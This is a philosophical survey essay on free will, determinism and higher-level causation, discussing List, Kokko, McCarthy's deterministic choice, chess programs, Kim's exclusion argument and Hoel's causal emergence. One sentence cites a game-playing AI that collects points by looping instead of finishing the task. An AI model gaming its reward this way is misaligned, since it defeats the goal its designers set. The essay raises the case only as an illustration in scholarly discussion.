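Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, defends the idea behind List's reply but not List's version of it. He first questions two common reasons for holding the entire past fixed. One is that nobody can change the past. That is true, but someone who votes no in a world with a different past hasn't changed the past. The other is that a possibility becomes more real as we hold more facts fixed. If so, the most real possibilities would be those with every fact fixed, including facts about the future, and only what actually happens would be possible.

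Knowles does accept a weaker reason, which is that questions about a person's options concern her actual situation. Anyone who leaves out part of that situation therefore needs to justify it, and ignorance of the details is not enough. List appeals to the sciences of behaviour. Knowles agrees that those sciences need options of some sort, but sees no reason why the options should depend on all the agent-level facts and no others.

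He argues that microscopic facts sometimes matter. If a thief has two pieces of shiny metal and only one is gold, their microscopic properties help to decide which of them he can bend with his teeth. (List could answer that the softness of gold is a large-scale fact as well, so this example is not decisive.)

Knowles's stronger point is that some agent-level facts should be left out when we work out what an agent's options are. Suppose we want to know which ice cream a boy called Freddy will buy. We first list the flavours on sale, which don't depend on his tastes, and then use his tastes to predict his choice. Knowles also doubts that behavioural scientists would be in trouble if human behaviour turned out to follow deterministic laws. They would presumably try to find out what the laws were.

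He therefore proposes what he calls "gap-agential" possibility. We hold fixed everything about the agent's external circumstances, down to the microscopic details, but leave a gap for her character, values, desires and intentions. The committee member could have voted no if nothing outside her own will ruled it out. This fits how excuses work, since "Anyone in my situation would have done the same" is a good excuse only if "my situation" leaves out the speaker's own character.

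This differs from saying she would have voted no if she had wanted to. A woman under hypnosis may have no wish to go for a walk, although she would go if she wanted to. Knowles can say she isn't free to go, because the hypnotist's influence comes from outside her will.

His proposal has its own problems. In a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws together imply the agent's present desires, so he has to leave out some of the distant past as well. He also needs to distinguish desires that belong to a person from those that compel her from outside, such as an addict's craving, and he admits that he has no full account of the difference.

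### Do levels add anything?

Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, argue that List's position is consistent only as a form of traditional compatibilism. To keep most of his view, they think he should openly give up the principle that the physical past is fixed and adopt "Supervenient Fixity", on which only the agent-level past and the laws of nature are fixed. In their example, a woman is deciding between tea and coffee. The actual physical state of her brain leads to tea, but a different physical state could have realized the same deliberation and led to coffee. Only tea is possible if the whole physical past is fixed, but both are possible under Supervenient Fixity. This leaves open whether she controls which one happens.

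The main positions differ in what they hold fixed:

| Position | Held fixed | Free to vary | Could there be options if psychology were deterministic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatibilism | The whole past and the laws | Nothing | No |
| List's view, as revised by Sekatskaya and Gebharter | The agent-level past and the laws | Physical details that make no difference to the agent-level past | No |
| Typical traditional compatibilism | Some facts about the agent, such as her character or abilities | Some of her other mental states, and the physical past or laws | Yes |
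| Knowles's view | The agent's external circumstances | Her character, values, desires and intentions | Yes |

List still has to reject step 4 of the consequence argument, but the distinction between levels gives him a principled limit on how different the past may be. When traditional compatibilists imagine the committee member voting no, they usually imagine that she wanted or believed something different beforehand, and an incompatibilist can object that this was not her situation. In List's alternative, everything she had thought, wanted and noticed is the same, and only physical details that made no difference to any of it have changed. That is closer to what libertarians ask for. It is also riskier, because a deterministic psychology would refute List's account of alternatives but not those of most other compatibilists.

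## Can a fully deterministic program have options?

A fully deterministic program can have options in the sense that it can list several actions, predict what each would lead to, and choose one based on those predictions. Philosophers disagree about whether these are real options. This sense doesn't require an open future at any level, so anyone who relies on it doesn't need List's claim that the future branches at the agent level. It also avoids a problem with that claim, that an open choice looks like a matter of luck.

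### The luck objection

Suppose the committee member has weighed the proposal and concluded that she should vote yes. On List's definition, she has an alternative only if a no vote is consistent with her entire agent-level history, including that conclusion. But then nothing she believes or wants settles how she votes. If she votes no, her vote seems like an accident rather than something she controlled.

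Van Inwagen replied to this kind of objection that "random" may just mean "undetermined", in which case the critic has only asserted that undetermined acts aren't free. Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, makes the objection more substantial by putting it in terms of reasons-responsiveness, the ability to act on one's reasons. If the committee member has good reasons to vote yes and they don't determine her vote, she may vote no, and to that extent she responds less well to her reasons. A one-in-a-million chance of this would hardly matter in practice, but Kokko argues that whenever the indeterminism makes a difference, it makes things worse, except when the options are equally good, where it does no harm.

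Dupré (1995), in *The Solution to the Problem of the Freedom of the Will*, similarly objects to the idea that chaotic processes in the brain might amplify quantum events into free acts. He points out that people who want free will do not want to be "random action generators".

List, in work with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, replies that a free act must also be one the agent can endorse, as Luther endorsed his defiance. Kokko asks whether Luther might still have renounced his views, given everything about him at the agent level, including what he endorsed. If he might have, he was lucky that he didn't, and it was partly luck that he acted freely. If he couldn't have, his psychology was deterministic at that moment, which rules out free will on List's account.

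### Kokko's amendment

Kokko accepts the deterministic answer and changes the theory to fit it. He divides a choice into a set of options and a choice function, which selects one option based on the agent's reasons. If we describe only the committee member's options, the outcome should be open, because otherwise something other than her reasons is limiting her. If we add the choice function, the outcome should be deterministic, because otherwise her reasons don't control it.

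Van Inwagen argued that nobody can deliberate between options while believing that only one of them is possible. Kokko replies that a person who deliberates expects to settle the matter by comparing the options and taking the best one. Deliberating only requires that she not know in advance which one that is. It would be stranger to think hard about a decision while expecting every option to remain just as open afterwards.

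Determinism can still do harm when it bypasses a person's reasons. In Kokko's example, Alice is a kleptomaniac who steals whenever she is in a shop. The problem with her situation is that we can predict the theft without knowing anything about her reasons.

The amendment also weakens List's argument from the behavioral sciences. Kokko agrees that decision theory has to include options, but notes that its models also include a rule for choosing among them, and that an ideal model would predict exactly what people do. So the models support the view that agents have options, but not that their choices are still undetermined once their reasons are taken into account.

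This solves the luck problem but weakens the claim that the committee member had options. List could say that she might have voted no with exactly the same thoughts and wishes, whereas Kokko can say only that a no vote was open to her if we leave her reasons out of the description. Kokko's position is therefore much closer to traditional compatibilism.

Kokko also needs a way to tell which motives belong in the choice function and which limit the options. In a later paper in the AISB (2025) proceedings, he suggests that a motive restricts freedom when it overrides the agent's interests as a whole. An addict's craving does this, while a firm moral conviction usually reflects an overall judgment. He applies the idea to a game-playing AI system that collects points by moving back and forth instead of heading for the finish. He calls it only a partial agent because it has nothing to weigh against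 its score.

### McCarthy's simple deterministic free will

A computer can run a choice function, and the computer scientist John McCarthy had already based a theory of free will on this fact. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, divides the mechanism behind an action into two parts. One works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the other decides which action is preferable and carries it out. Any person, animal or machine that works this way has simple deterministic free will.

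McCarthy writes Result(*a*, *s*) for the situation that follows if the agent does *a* in situation *s*. A list of such results is a nondeterministic theory, because it gives the outcome of each action without specifying which action will occur. For two actions *a* and *b*, the choice is then:

Choose(*a*, *b*, *s*) = *a* if the agent prefers Result(*a*, *s*) to Result(*b*, *s*), and *b* otherwise.

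Adding this rule makes the theory deterministic. In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" can do one thing that leaves him with $2 million or another that leaves him with $1 million. These results don't imply which he will do until they are combined with the rule and his preference for more money, which together imply that he takes the $2 million.

The branching is therefore in the agent's model of its situation. McCarthy doesn't need branching in the histories that the laws of nature permit, which is where List locates it. The results in the model are approximations good enough for making a decision, not complete states of the world.

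### A program with three moves

Suppose a chess program considers a pawn move, a knight move and a bishop move. It works out the likely continuation of each, scores the moves 2, 5 and 3, and plays the knight move. Could it have played the bishop move?

A fully deterministic program can have options in its own reasoning. The bishop move was on the program's list, the program worked out where the move would lead, and it would have played the move if no other had scored higher. It had no basis for ruling the move out until it had compared the scores. McCarthy (2000) argues that a program that decides by reasoning has not yet computed what it will do, so it should treat as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. A chess program can't consider only the move it will play, because it has to compare moves to find out which one that is.

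Suppose we run the program twice more, first in exactly the same position and then with an extra enemy pawn that makes the knight move a blunder but leaves the other moves' scores unchanged.

| Run | Pawn move | Knight move | Bishop move | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 5 | 3 | Knight |
| Exact rerun | 2 | 5 | 3 | Knight |
| Extra enemy pawn | 2 | 1 | 3 | Bishop |

The exact rerun produces the knight move every time. The bishop move can still have been an option, because calling it one doesn't imply that the program would sometimes play it with the same scores. If the program did that, a programmer would look for a bug. The run with the extra pawn is more informative because it shows that the choice depends on the evaluation.

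The program doesn't have alternatives in List's sense here. If its agent-level history includes the three scores and the rule for comparing them, only the knight move is consistent with that history.

### Cars, chess programs and people

McAllester's *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005) gives a looser account, in which "the computer could move this pawn" just means that the move is legal. A reader objected that a thrown rock would then have free will too, since it could go in one direction or another. McCarthy's account excludes the rock because it doesn't represent or compare its possible paths.

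McCarthy's criterion also excludes some very good players. The usual tic-tac-toe program considers its possible moves, but the game has so few positions that a programmer could instead store the right move for each in a table. Ken Thompson did this for chess endgames with five or fewer pieces. The two tic-tac-toe programs would play identically, but only the one that considers its moves would have simple deterministic free will. The criterion therefore concerns a system's internal structure and not just its behavior. Dennett's intentional stance, by contrast, would work equally well on both programs.

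Behavior can still be evidence of structure. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape pulls a lever to push a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, which makes 64 combinations. If the ape practised on 32 of them and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that the ape could predict where the prize would go. He doubted that frogs compare consequences when they catch flies, but said that the right physiological evidence could change his mind.

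By this standard, much human behavior doesn't involve free will either. People practise a skill partly so that they no longer have to compare consequences, and someone who brakes when a child runs into the road isn't choosing in McCarthy's sense.

McCarthy treats free will as a matter of degree. A car has none because it doesn't consider alternatives. A chess program has a little because it considers different moves, but it usually scores them one at a time and compares only the scores. A person has much more because she can compare consequences in detail and think about a set of options as a whole. For example, a chess player may try to leave an opponent with few good moves, and someone may drive to work instead of cycling so that she can shop on the way home. People sometimes reduce their own options on purpose, as when they make a marriage vow. McCarthy also distinguishes having choices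 from knowing that one has them, since knowing takes more structure.

### Does choice require determinism?

Some writers argue that choice requires determinism. In *Physicalism and the Bogey of Determinism* (1974), Sloman holds that any coherent notion of free will depends on it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls his version of this view "Requiredism" in *Thou Art Physics* (2008). He argues that a person and her deliberation are part of physics, and that she could not control her actions if her deliberation did not lawfully lead to them. In his view, people think determinism leaves them nothing to determine because they imagine "me" and "physics" as rival causes of the future.

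If the chess program's scores had no reliable effect on its moves, calculating them would be useless. But this shows only that control needs a dependable link between evaluation and action. A program that played its highest-scoring move 999 times in 1,000 would still have a great deal of control. Yudkowsky's own argument requires only "patches of determinism", not a fully deterministic universe.

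It does not refute incompatibilism either. Someone could agree that choice needs determinism, insist that it also needs an undetermined future, and conclude that free will is impossible.

### What "could have" covers

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, try to show that "could have done otherwise" can be true in a deterministic universe. Their example comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in conditions "as they precisely were". Taylor and Dennett take "Austin could have holed the putt" to mean that he holes it in at least one possible world within some set *X*.

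If *X* contains only worlds that exactly match ours up to the putt, determinism makes the claim false. Taylor and Dennett see no good reason to make *X* so narrow. Austin said that further experiments might confirm that he could have holed it, but no later putt would take place in exactly the same conditions. But *X* can't include every possible world, because if it contained worlds in which a hopeless golfer had taken years of lessons, that golfer "could have" holed the putt too. Taylor and Dennett want *X* to contain worlds similar to ours, and they admit that this is vague.

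They then turn to chess programs. A program that uses a pseudo-random number generator will play a varied series of games, but it will play exactly the same series again if someone restarts the computer from cold. Even so, an observer can learn from the games what the program is able to do. Suppose one program includes instructions for castling, another lacks them, and neither castles in today's game. The difference between them is real, and it is natural to say that only the first could have castled.

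Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* objects that a computer connected to a source of quantum randomness would not repeat its games. That is true, but the luck objection applies here too, because a Geiger counter would make the program's moves more varied without giving it more control over them.

This broad sense of possibility captures general abilities better than particular choices. In this sense, Austin could have holed a putt he missed because he holes most putts like it, but an incompatibilist asks whether he could have holed that particular one. This sense also resembles the traditional compatibilist reading that List rejected with his example of the pianist who froze at an audition.

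### Decision theory and AI systems

In *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*, Maier (2023) argues that some AI systems plausibly have free will already. He takes the concept from decision theory, in which an agent faces several options and must choose one. On his account, having free will means regularly facing such situations and making choices that take effect. It requires neither consciousness nor moral responsibility, and Maier thinks dolphins have it when they choose between routes to the same place.

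Maier thinks decision theory has to be a *true* model of a system, not just a *useful* one, because it can be a useful model of a drone or a marionette. He argues that it is true of AlphaZero, Google's system for chess and other board games, because the system appears to consider its moves and choose among them, and because the objections fail. One objection is that a program can do only what its programmers have specified. Maier accepts this for a pocket calculator, which has to answer 8 when someone enters 4 + 4. But AlphaZero relies on neural networks that learned from large amounts of data, and if such learning counts as programming, human brains may be programmed too.

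Maier's argument is weak where it appeals to appearances. A table of stored moves could look just as thoughtful from the outside, so the argument needs something like McCarthy's criterion. AlphaZero meets it because it searches through possible continuations before it moves. Maier also notes that AlphaZero and ChatGPT can respond differently to the same input, while a calculator cannot. This adds little, since a deterministic machine can vary its responses by using a pseudo-random number generator. The relevant difference is that a calculator doesn't compare alternatives.

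### Fisher's objection

The philosopher Margaret Boden and Aaron Sloman each argued that AI offers a new understanding of free action that removes its conflict with science. As computers come to plan and pursue purposes, they thought, it will become clear how free action is possible. Fisher (1983), in *A note on free will and artificial intelligence*, replied that AI might achieve much of what they expected and still not help. The conflict, in his words, is between "the necessity demanded by scientific knowledge and the possibility demanded by free action". Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Fisher's Argument* reconstructs his reasoning like this:

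1. If a machine can act freely, so can a human being.
2. If determinism is true, no human being can act freely.
3. Determinism is true.
4. So no machine can act freely.

The argument is valid, but step 3 goes beyond what physics has established, and step 2 is incompatibilism itself, so the argument gives a compatibilist no reason to change her mind. Fisher's denials are better supported. The chess program shows that a deterministic system can compare alternatives and act on the result, but neither it nor a more capable program would show that free will requires nothing more.

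A related charge is that options which exist only in a program's calculations aren't real. A reader of *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010), a blog post about Taylor and Dennett's paper, put it on the incompatibilist's behalf: the other possible worlds are imaginary, and nobody can choose to go to one. (The reader himself disagreed, because he thought a choice has moral weight only if it reflects the person's thinking.)

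The charge is partly right, because representing an action doesn't make it possible. If the navigation computer lists a route over a collapsed bridge, that route is not an option. McCarthy's 2000 paper gives a test that doesn't depend on what the system represents. We imagine disconnecting a part of the world, such as a person or a program, and supplying its outputs ourselves. The part *can* bring about a result if some sequence of outputs would produce it. In one of his examples, a simple automaton sends a 2 to a counter that starts at 0 and never goes down. The automaton can put the counter at 1, because sending a 1 would do so, but it won't. McCarthy summed this up as "I can, but I won't", a phrase he credited to his daughter Sarah.

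By this test, the bishop move was a real option, since the piece would have moved if the program had sent that output. Crossing the collapsed bridge is not an option, because no output from the navigation computer would get the driver across.

What a person can do depends on where we imagine disconnecting her and substituting other signals. If we replace the signals to her joints, she can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would achieve it. If we replace the nerve impulses to her muscles, she can't jump over the building, but she can ride a unicycle even if she has never learned. If we replace only her decisions, she can't dial the president's private number unless she knows it. McCarthy thinks each of these notions of "can" is useful for some purpose. If we replaced nothing, she could do only what she actually does, and he regards that notion as superfluous. An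 incompatibilist would answer that, if determinism is true, that notion is the only one that matters for free will.

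## Do beliefs and goals cause anything if neurons or circuits already do the work?

List's definition of free will requires an agent to have options and to control which one she takes. For the committee member to have that control, her intention to vote yes must cause her arm to go up. But neurons fire and muscles contract when she votes, and these events seem to raise her arm without her intention contributing anything. The same worry applies to software, because the currents in a computer's circuits seem to produce every output by themselves.

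### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument against nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend on physical states without being identical to them. List holds a view of this kind, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls the argument the leading objection to it. Applied to the vote, it runs roughly like this:

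1. The intention supervenes on a state of the committee member's brain but is not identical to it, since other brain states could have realized the same intention.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Here, the brain state is sufficient for the arm to rise.
3. No event has two sufficient causes at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot.
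4. Ordinary actions are not overdetermined in this way.
5. So the intention does not cause the arm to rise.

*Type Physicalism and Causal Exclusion* calls step 3 Kim's causal exclusion principle. One can avoid the conclusion by denying step 1 and holding that the intention is the brain state, so the argument is a problem only for people who think the two are distinct.

Kim's argument would also imply that software causes nothing. Suppose a bank's program stores the rule "decline anyone who earns less than £20,000", and it declines an applicant who earns £18,000. The rule supervenes on electric charges in memory cells, and many other patterns of charge could have stored it. Those charges, together with the rest of the circuit, are sufficient for the word "declined" to appear on the screen. By Kim's reasoning, the rule therefore did nothing, and no software bug has ever caused a computer to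 crash.

The argument may also apply to neurons and transistors, because they supervene on particles. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) describes the worry that all causal powers would "drain away" to the lowest level. Anyone who uses the argument to show that neurons are causes and beliefs aren't therefore has to explain why it doesn't rule out neurons too. This is a good reason to suspect that one of the argument's steps is wrong, though it doesn't show which one.

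### Two tests for a cause

Christian List and the philosopher Peter Menzies reject step 3 in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. They argue that a sufficient condition need not be a cause. Taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for a man not to get pregnant, but it makes no difference, since he wouldn't have got pregnant anyway.

A difference-making cause has to pass two tests. In similar situations, the effect must occur when the cause is present, and it must not occur when the cause is absent. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but it fails the second test because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target. The target's being red passes both tests.

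We can run the same tests on the loan program by changing one thing at a time:

| Situation | Rule | Where the rule is stored | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual case | Decline below £20,000 | Memory block A | Declined |
| New rule | Decline below £15,000 | Memory block A | Approved |
| Same rule, new place | Decline below £20,000 | Memory block B | Declined |

The rule passes both tests. The particular charges in block A were sufficient for the refusal, but they fail the second test, because the program would still decline the applicant if the rule were stored in block B instead. Operating systems routinely move programs around in memory without affecting loan decisions.

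A critic could answer that the real cause is a physical state, in which some cells or other hold some pattern that encodes the rule. That state passes both tests, but it is just the rule under a long physical description, so the critic has conceded that the rule is a cause. This fits Butterfield's argument that multiple realizability doesn't prevent reduction, since a definition can list all the realizations with "or" between them. He still endorses List and Menzies's defence of higher-level causes, so their defence doesn't need List's further claim that we can't reduce the higher level.

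List and Menzies also discuss an experiment by the neuroscientist Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. From the neurons' average firing rates, a program predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average, and List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention made the difference, not the exact sequence. The experiment does support treating the average rate, rather than the exact sequence, as the cause. But an average firing rate is still a fact about neurons, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the cause has to be mental.

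### Which alternatives count?

The second test depends on what we imagine in place of the actual state. List and Menzies call a causal relation *realization-insensitive* if the effect would still occur after small changes in how the cause is realized. They treat whether a relation is realization-insensitive as an empirical question whose answer varies from system to system.

In the loan program, which details count as causes depends on which alternative we treat as nearest. A memory cell tolerates slightly more or less charge, so the exact number of electrons makes no difference to the decision. But flipping a single bit can change 20,000 to 3,616, and then the program approves the loan. If we treat that flip as the nearest alternative, the exact pattern of bits also makes a difference, so the rule and the bits are both causes.

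List and Menzies prove that, on their account, an effect can have causes at both levels only when the causal relation is realization-sensitive. Otherwise, either level can exclude the other. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson things, the crimson, not the redness, would be the cause. When a higher-level cause is realization-insensitive, it excludes its own realizer. They think this is the normal case for mental states, which would mean that the intention, not the particular neural state that realized it, caused the committee member's arm to rise.

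List and Menzies make the surprising claim that a mental state can cause an action when its neural realizer does not. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* contrasts this claim with the "conciliationist" reply to Kim, on which the mental state and its physical realizer both cause the action and this double causation is harmless. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to their account and doubts that it refutes the exclusion principle for difference-making causes. List's theory of free will does not need the surprising claim. It requires that physical states not be the *exclusive* explanation of an action, which the conciliationist accepts.

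Kim also objected that his argument was about production, in which a cause generates its effect, and that this is a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained clearly what production is, and that scientists look for difference-makers when they run randomized trials. This is a good answer if we want causes for explanation and control, since a bank that wants to approve more loans needs to know about the rule its software follows. It won't satisfy someone who thinks a cause must push, because the charges in the circuit, not the rule, push the electrons around.

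### Control variables and currents

Causes often come in degrees. The philosopher Adina Roskies, whom List quotes, describes control variables as parameters that, when changed, systematically change other variables. The £20,000 threshold is one, because the program declines more applicants as the bank raises it and fewer as the bank lowers it. No single voltage in the computer has this relation to the number of loans. Researchers look for similar variables in language models by altering the models' internal states and seeing how the output changes.

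The philosopher John Campbell makes the stronger claim that, for human actions, the control variables are psychological and there are none at the physical level. List adds that giving people information and reasons usually influences them more effectively than acting on their brains. There are exceptions, since anaesthetics and alcohol are physical and change behavior quite systematically. Campbell's claim is more plausible for specific actions, because no drug makes people vote yes on one proposal and no on the next.

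The physicist George Ellis argues that a program controls whether current flows through a given transistor at a given moment. He regards this as top-down causation, in which a higher level acts on a lower one. If a technician loads a chess program and then a payroll program, different currents flow through the same chip. The electrons still obey the laws of physics, and each transistor still switches according to the voltage on it. But those laws alone don't determine the voltages, which also depend on the program someone loaded.

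Butterfield shows that most of Ellis's types of top-down causation fit, at least in part, into his own framework of low-level states, groupings and laws. He also notes that Ellis assumes the levels mesh, which gives the higher level a deterministic law of its own. This assumption is reasonable for digital computers, because engineers design them so that small voltage differences don't affect the program's next step.

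The claim that the stored rule causes a later event, such as the refusal, is different from the claim that the rule acts, at the same moment, on the cells that store it. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* that intervention tests can't establish the second claim. We can't change a higher-level state without also changing its base, so we can't alter the rule alone and see what happens to the cells. This objection seems right, but the table of loan decisions requires only the first claim.

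Ohmura and colleagues want more than that because they think an agent must start its own actions. They propose that the higher level has its own laws, which set targets, and that feedback brings the physical level into line with those targets. In their mathematics, a sequence selects which higher-level functions the system uses, and this sequence does not supervene on the physical level. This departs much further from ordinary physicalism than anything in List or Ellis. In an ordinary computer, whatever selects a function is also data in memory, so it is hard to see how the proposal could apply there.

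### Measuring the difference

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to turn the question of which level does the causal work into a calculation. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a quantity called effective information, which came out of work on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. We put a system into each of its *n* states equally often and record the state that follows. Effective information is the number of bits that the first state provides about the second:

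EI = H(E) − H(E | C)

Here *C* is the state we set and *E* is the state that follows. H(E) is our uncertainty about the next state before we know which state we set, and H(E | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

Hoel describes a family of noisy systems. In the four-state version, state 4 always leads back to itself. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to state 1, 2 or 3, with probability 1/3 for each.

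- *Low level:* All four next states are equally likely overall, so H(E) = 2 bits. If we set state 4, no uncertainty remains. If we set any other state, which we do three-quarters of the time, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits remain. So H(E | C) ≈ ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19, and EI ≈ 0.81 bits.
- *After grouping:* Let A stand for states 1, 2 and 3, and B for state 4. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If we set A and B equally often, H(E) = 1 and H(E | C) = 0, so EI = 1 bit.

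The cruder description has more effective information than the complete one. Hoel calls this causal emergence and compares it to the way an error-correcting code gets a clear message through a noisy channel. The gain is larger with eight states, where effective information is 0.55 bits at the low level and still 1 bit after grouping. As the number of states grows, the low-level figure approaches zero.

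### Where the gain comes from

Grouping states can't raise effective information if every state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. Effective information is then already log₂ *n*, the maximum for a system with *n* states, and grouping only reduces *n*. The four-bit machine with the hidden bits is an example. Its 16 states never merge, so its effective information is 4 bits at the low level and less under any grouping.

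Grouping that machine's states by what the display shows gives an effective information of zero, because either display is equally likely to lead to 0 or 1. Yet the same grouping made the machine's future look open. List wants the agent level to have both open futures and causal power, and these therefore conflict. He has to answer that they concern different moments, with the committee member's vote open before she forms her intention and reliably produced by that intention afterward.

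A deterministic system can show a gain if it merges states. An AND gate, a basic component of computers, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so three of the four possible input combinations produce the same output. Its effective information is again 0.81 bits, and it rises to 1 bit if we group the input combinations into "both on" and "not both on". In Hoel's example, a network of six AND gates goes from 2.43 to 3 bits without any noise.

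Any gain must therefore come from noise or merging. Ordinary circuits have plenty of merging, but perhaps not at the lowest physical level. Different inputs to an AND gate lead to the same state only if we leave out the heat it gives off and other physical traces. In classical mechanics, two different complete states of a closed system never become the same state, so a full enough description would contain no merging.

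Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes in a system with neither noise nor merging. He replies that if all uncertainty were just ignorance, this would matter only for a model of the entire universe, where causation would disappear anyway because nobody could intervene from outside. If he is right, Kim's step 2 is also in doubt, since it relies on physical causes at that level. But effective information then can't settle a dispute with someone worried about the universe as a whole.

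### Is it only a matter of counting?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the gain is an artefact of how Hoel's calculation weights states. The calculation gives equal weight to every low-level state and then, separately, equal weight to every group of those states, and these weightings don't match. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson agrees that people scratch their noses because they itch, and says that no sensible reductionist denies it, but he objects to the claim that the mathematics counts against reductionism.

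In the four-state system, for example, if we set states 1 to 4 equally often, we set group A three-quarters of the time and group B one-quarter. With those weights, the grouped system has 0.81 bits of effective information, the same as the low-level system, so grouping no longer increases it. Aaronson adds that knowing the complete state always lets us predict at least as well as knowing the group, because we can work out the group from the state.

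Hoel answers that prediction isn't causation. To find out how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we try it on and off, and we don't weight those positions by the number of atomic arrangements that realize each. This fairly describes how experimenters work, and it makes equal weights a sensible choice for studying switches. But it doesn't show that the extra 0.19 bits are in the system rather than in the choice of experiment. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) offers some further support, since higher-level gains appeared under every measure it tested except overall effective information calculated with observed frequencies instead of equal weights. That exception is close to Aaronson's case.

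In one of Hoel's examples, the best grouping combines seven states that have different effects. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, reports the criticism that such groupings can make an intervention ambiguous. For example, "raise total cholesterol" is not a well-defined experiment, because the effect on the heart depends on which kind of cholesterol goes up. The survey also notes that the calculation requires complete knowledge of the low-level dynamics, which nobody has for a brain. It cites the philosopher Joe Dewhurst's argument that Hoel has found better explanations rather than new causal powers. Better explanations may be enough for List, because he treats explanatory success as evidence of what is real.

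### The theory since 2025

*Causal Emergence 2.0* replaces effective information with a score for each description, equal to its *determinism* minus its *degeneracy*. Determinism is high when each state has few possible effects, and degeneracy is high when many states share the same effect. The score ranges from 0 to 1, so the low-level description no longer gets an advantage from having more states. Grouping the states of the four-state system raises its score from about 0.41 to 1.

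Hoel says the new version doesn't depend on equal weights, and that holds in this example, where the score still rises from 0.41 to 0.81 with Aaronson's weights. But the information is 0.81 bits at both levels. The score rises only because the formula divides by 2 bits for four states and by 1 bit for two groups, so Aaronson could say that the counting problem has just moved to the division. Hoel has another version that avoids this division. It is built from how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects, and it rises from 0.33 to 1 for the same system with either set of weights.

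The old theory selected a single best level, which could leave the low level with no causal role. The new theory also avoids this strange consequence, because each level contributes whatever it adds to the levels below it. This is closer to the conciliationist reply to Kim than to List and Menzies's claim that higher-level causes exclude lower ones.

*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the calculation to every possible grouping. Even a system with eight states has 4,140 of them, and most are useless. In a six-state example, the low-level score is 0.63, one grouping into three pairs raises it to 0.84, and another set of three groups lowers it to 0.13. In a five-state example, only 5 of the 52 possible descriptions add anything. This is the best evidence from Hoel's work that levels are not simply up to the observer, because once the rules of the score are fixed, the system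 determines which groupings do well. The paper's main illustration is a computer with its logic gates, machine code and operating system, but its calculations are for much smaller systems whose dynamics are completely known.

Others have worked on related gaps. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats Hoel's theory as a special case and sets two requirements for a good grouping: the grouped system must reproduce the low-level dynamics, and each group must be a good stand-in for the states it summarizes. The second requirement is directly relevant to the cholesterol problem. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) separates what each cause contributes alone from what several contribute only in combination. For example, if a light changes whenever someone flips either of two switches, knowing one switch's position doesn't help us predict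 whether the light is on unless we also know the other's.

In *What is Stochastic Supervenience?*, Zhang (2025) loosens supervenience so that a low-level state fixes the probabilities of higher-level states without always determining a single one. Kim had called this idea coherent and worth considering. Zhang uses a gain in effective information as one sign that a higher-level description does more than throw away detail, so the dispute about weights also applies to his method.

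### The thermostat

The two counterfactual tests rule out some proposed causes. Suppose a programmer adds a comment to the loan program's code that reads "be generous to applicants". The computer ignores comments, so deleting this one would not change the program's decisions. If someone said that the program approved a loan because it wanted to be generous, they would be citing a state that makes no difference to the outcome.

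But a thermostat easily passes this test. If it is set to 20°C in a room at 18°C, it turns on the heating. If someone turns the setting down to 15°C, the heating stays off. If someone replaces the dial with a digital display and keeps the setting at 20°C, the heating still comes on. The setting is a difference-making cause, and also a control variable, because each degree changes how warm the room gets.

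This doesn't give the thermostat causal control in List's sense, which requires that a system's *intentional* states make the difference. The tests can establish that the setting matters, but not whether it is a goal. The same is true of the loan program. Its rule causes refusals, but a programmer can explain every one without supposing that the program believes anything about the applicant or wants to protect the bank's money.

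## What separates a processor, an expert system and a candidate general intelligence?

The three differ mainly in what their software does. All of them run on circuits that follow fixed rules, and all have a software level. But only some programs build a picture of a situation, compare ways of dealing with it, and try another when one fails.

Five questions help to distinguish these three kinds of system: whether the system represents the world, whether it has goals, whether it compares options, whether it revises its plans, and whether describing it as an agent explains more than describing it as a mechanism.

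A thermostat represents one fact, the temperature of the room, and has a setting that we might call a goal. It doesn't compare heating the room with leaving it cold, and it has no plan to revise. The rule "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heating" explains everything it does, so we don't need to say that it wants the room to be warm.

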